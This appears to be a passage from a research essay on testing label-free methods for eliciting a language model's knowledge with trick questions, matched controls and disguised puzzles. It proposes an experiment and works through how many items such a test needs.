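If every question in a test has a tempting wrong answer, a model can do well by always rejecting the tempting answer. A matched control prevents this by asking a similar question whose intuitive answer is correct. For example, if a pear and a fridge cost $140 together and the pear costs $100 more than the fridge, the fridge costs $20, but the intuitive answer is $40. In the control, the pear costs $100, so $40 is correct. The two repaired versions of the greenhouse problem form a similar pair, because 1/2 is correct when Bob pulls out a plant and wrong when the inspector reports.

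Controls also fix a scoring problem in contrast-consistent search, where swapping the two groups can give a purely intuitive probe a perfect score on the shopping problems. With equal numbers of originals and controls, that probe is right only on the controls before the swap and only on the originals after it, so it scores 50 percent either way.

In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (October 2026) tested Jev on all 150 reflection questions and a control for each. Jev is a model from the company TypeSafe that gives a probability for each option on a list without writing out any reasoning. Each question had four options, including the correct and the intuitive answer. Jev chose correctly on 99 percent of the originals and 96 percent of the controls, so it was not just avoiding answers that look obvious.

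The result is encouraging for label-free methods, which also have a model quickly judge an answer supplied in the prompt. Jev only had to check each listed price against the question, while the people in the earlier study had to find the price themselves, so comparing its score with their 38 percent is unfair to them. Avena and colleagues also found that models did better on multiple-choice versions of their problems, partly because seeing the correct option can help a model work out how to reach it. But TypeSafe built Jev to make judgements, so its score does not show how a base model would do. The questions have also been public since 2023.

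Jev did much worse when it had to work out something the problem did not state. In simple two-player games where the obvious move was a mistake, it chose the best move only 33 percent of the time. When Yang and colleagues told it what the opponent would do, it was right 98 percent of the time. It could usually predict the opponent's move when asked separately, so it had trouble only when it had to do both steps at once. Bertrand's box may resemble these games more than the shopping problems, because a solver first has to work out how often each box would produce a gold coin.

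Some of the controls were ambiguous too. One stated that 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours and asked how long the same 7 people need for 4 jackets. The intended answer was 4 hours, but if each person makes a whole jacket, it is 7. Jev got 88 percent of the controls right in the first run. The researchers then added a sentence saying that workers share every job evenly and fixed a similar fault in the questions about growth, and Jev got 96 percent right. Without these changes, the study would have counted several faults in the questions as errors by the model.

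### An experiment that could separate the three views

A direct test of label-free methods could combine these precautions:

1. Write 30 problems with different structures and tell each as five new stories, which gives 150 disguised versions. Write a matched control for each one.
2. Have several people solve every item from the wording alone, and rewrite any on which they disagree.
3. Give ten of the disguised versions to each of 1,500 people, which yields 100 answers per item. Replace any item on which no single wrong answer is more popular than the correct one.
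4. Turn each item into three claims, with the correct answer, the intuitive answer and another wrong answer.
5. Run the label-free methods described earlier on one base model, first with immediate verdicts and then with a chain of thought before each verdict.
6. Train the same base model on true labels for 20 of the structures and test it on the other 10, rotating until it has been tested on all 30.
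7. Code each result as correct, intuitive or other.

Training on true labels, like the labelled probe suggested earlier, shows whether the model could have answered at all. Holding back whole problem structures from training matters because a model trained on some shopping problems could solve the rest by learning to halve a difference.

A base model may write out its chain of thought only if the prompt contains worked examples. These examples should come from ordinary problems, because a solved trick question would give the model a correct label.

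The test should also include altered versions of puzzles in which calculation, intuition and memory give different answers. Suppose a bat and three identical balls cost $1.60 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than one ball. Each ball costs 15 cents, since the bat is then $1.15 and the three balls are 45 cents, for a total of $1.60. The intuitive answer is probably 20 cents, which comes from dividing the remaining 60 cents among three balls. A model that reuses the memorised solution to the original one-ball puzzle will halve the 60 cents and answer 30 cents.

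Because both the correct and the intuitive labels are known, a researcher testing Internal Coherence Maximization could calculate how well the model predicts each set and compare the scores before running any search. The researcher could then run the search twice, starting once from eight correct labels and once from eight intuitive ones, to see whether both runs end with the same labels.

### How many items are enough

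The number of items limits how small a difference the test can detect. If a method is right about half the time on *n* unrelated items, the standard error of its score, a measure of how much chance typically shifts it, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

If a method guesses between two answers, the standard error of its score is about 11 percentage points on 20 items, the size of Avena and colleagues' set of counterintuitive problems, and about 4 points on 150. Such a method could easily score 60 percent by chance on 20 items, but would be unlikely to on 150. Asking the same 20 questions four times, as Avena and colleagues did, makes each model's score on those questions more precise but gives no information about other questions.

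The 4-point figure is too low if many items share a structure, because a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. The 150 questions by Hagendorff and colleagues are of three kinds, with 50 questions in each. If results within each kind had a correlation of 0.2, the set would be equivalent to only about 14 unrelated items by the formula used earlier for panels of judges, with a standard error of 13 points. With the same correlation within each structure, thirty structures with five stories each would be equivalent to about 83 unrelated items, with a standard error of between 5 and 6 points.

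### What each view predicts

On items that the model can solve after training on true labels, the three views predict different results:

| Version | Coherence leads to the correct answer | The most prominent answer wins | The model relies on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous original | Correct | Published or intuitive answer, whichever is more prominent | Correct |
| Disguised version | Correct | Intuitive | Less accurate than on the original |
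| Control that resembles the original | Correct | Correct | Solution to the original, which is now wrong |
| Bat and three balls | 15 cents | 20 cents | 30 cents |

The coherence view would have the strongest support if a method did about as well on the disguised versions as training on true labels, even after starting from intuitive labels. The strongest support for the prominence view would be the method giving intuitive answers to items that a model trained on true labels answered correctly without a chain of thought. If the method and true-label training both produced intuitive answers until the model could write out its reasoning, the more likely explanation would be that the model had not worked out the correct answer in time for an immediate verdict.

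Results could also differ between structures, and the human answers would then help explain why. If the answers that tempt people are also the most prominent ones in a model trained on their writing, the method should fail most often on the items that mislead the most people. If it fails mainly on items with long calculations, regardless of how popular their wrong answers are, difficulty would explain the failures better than intuition.
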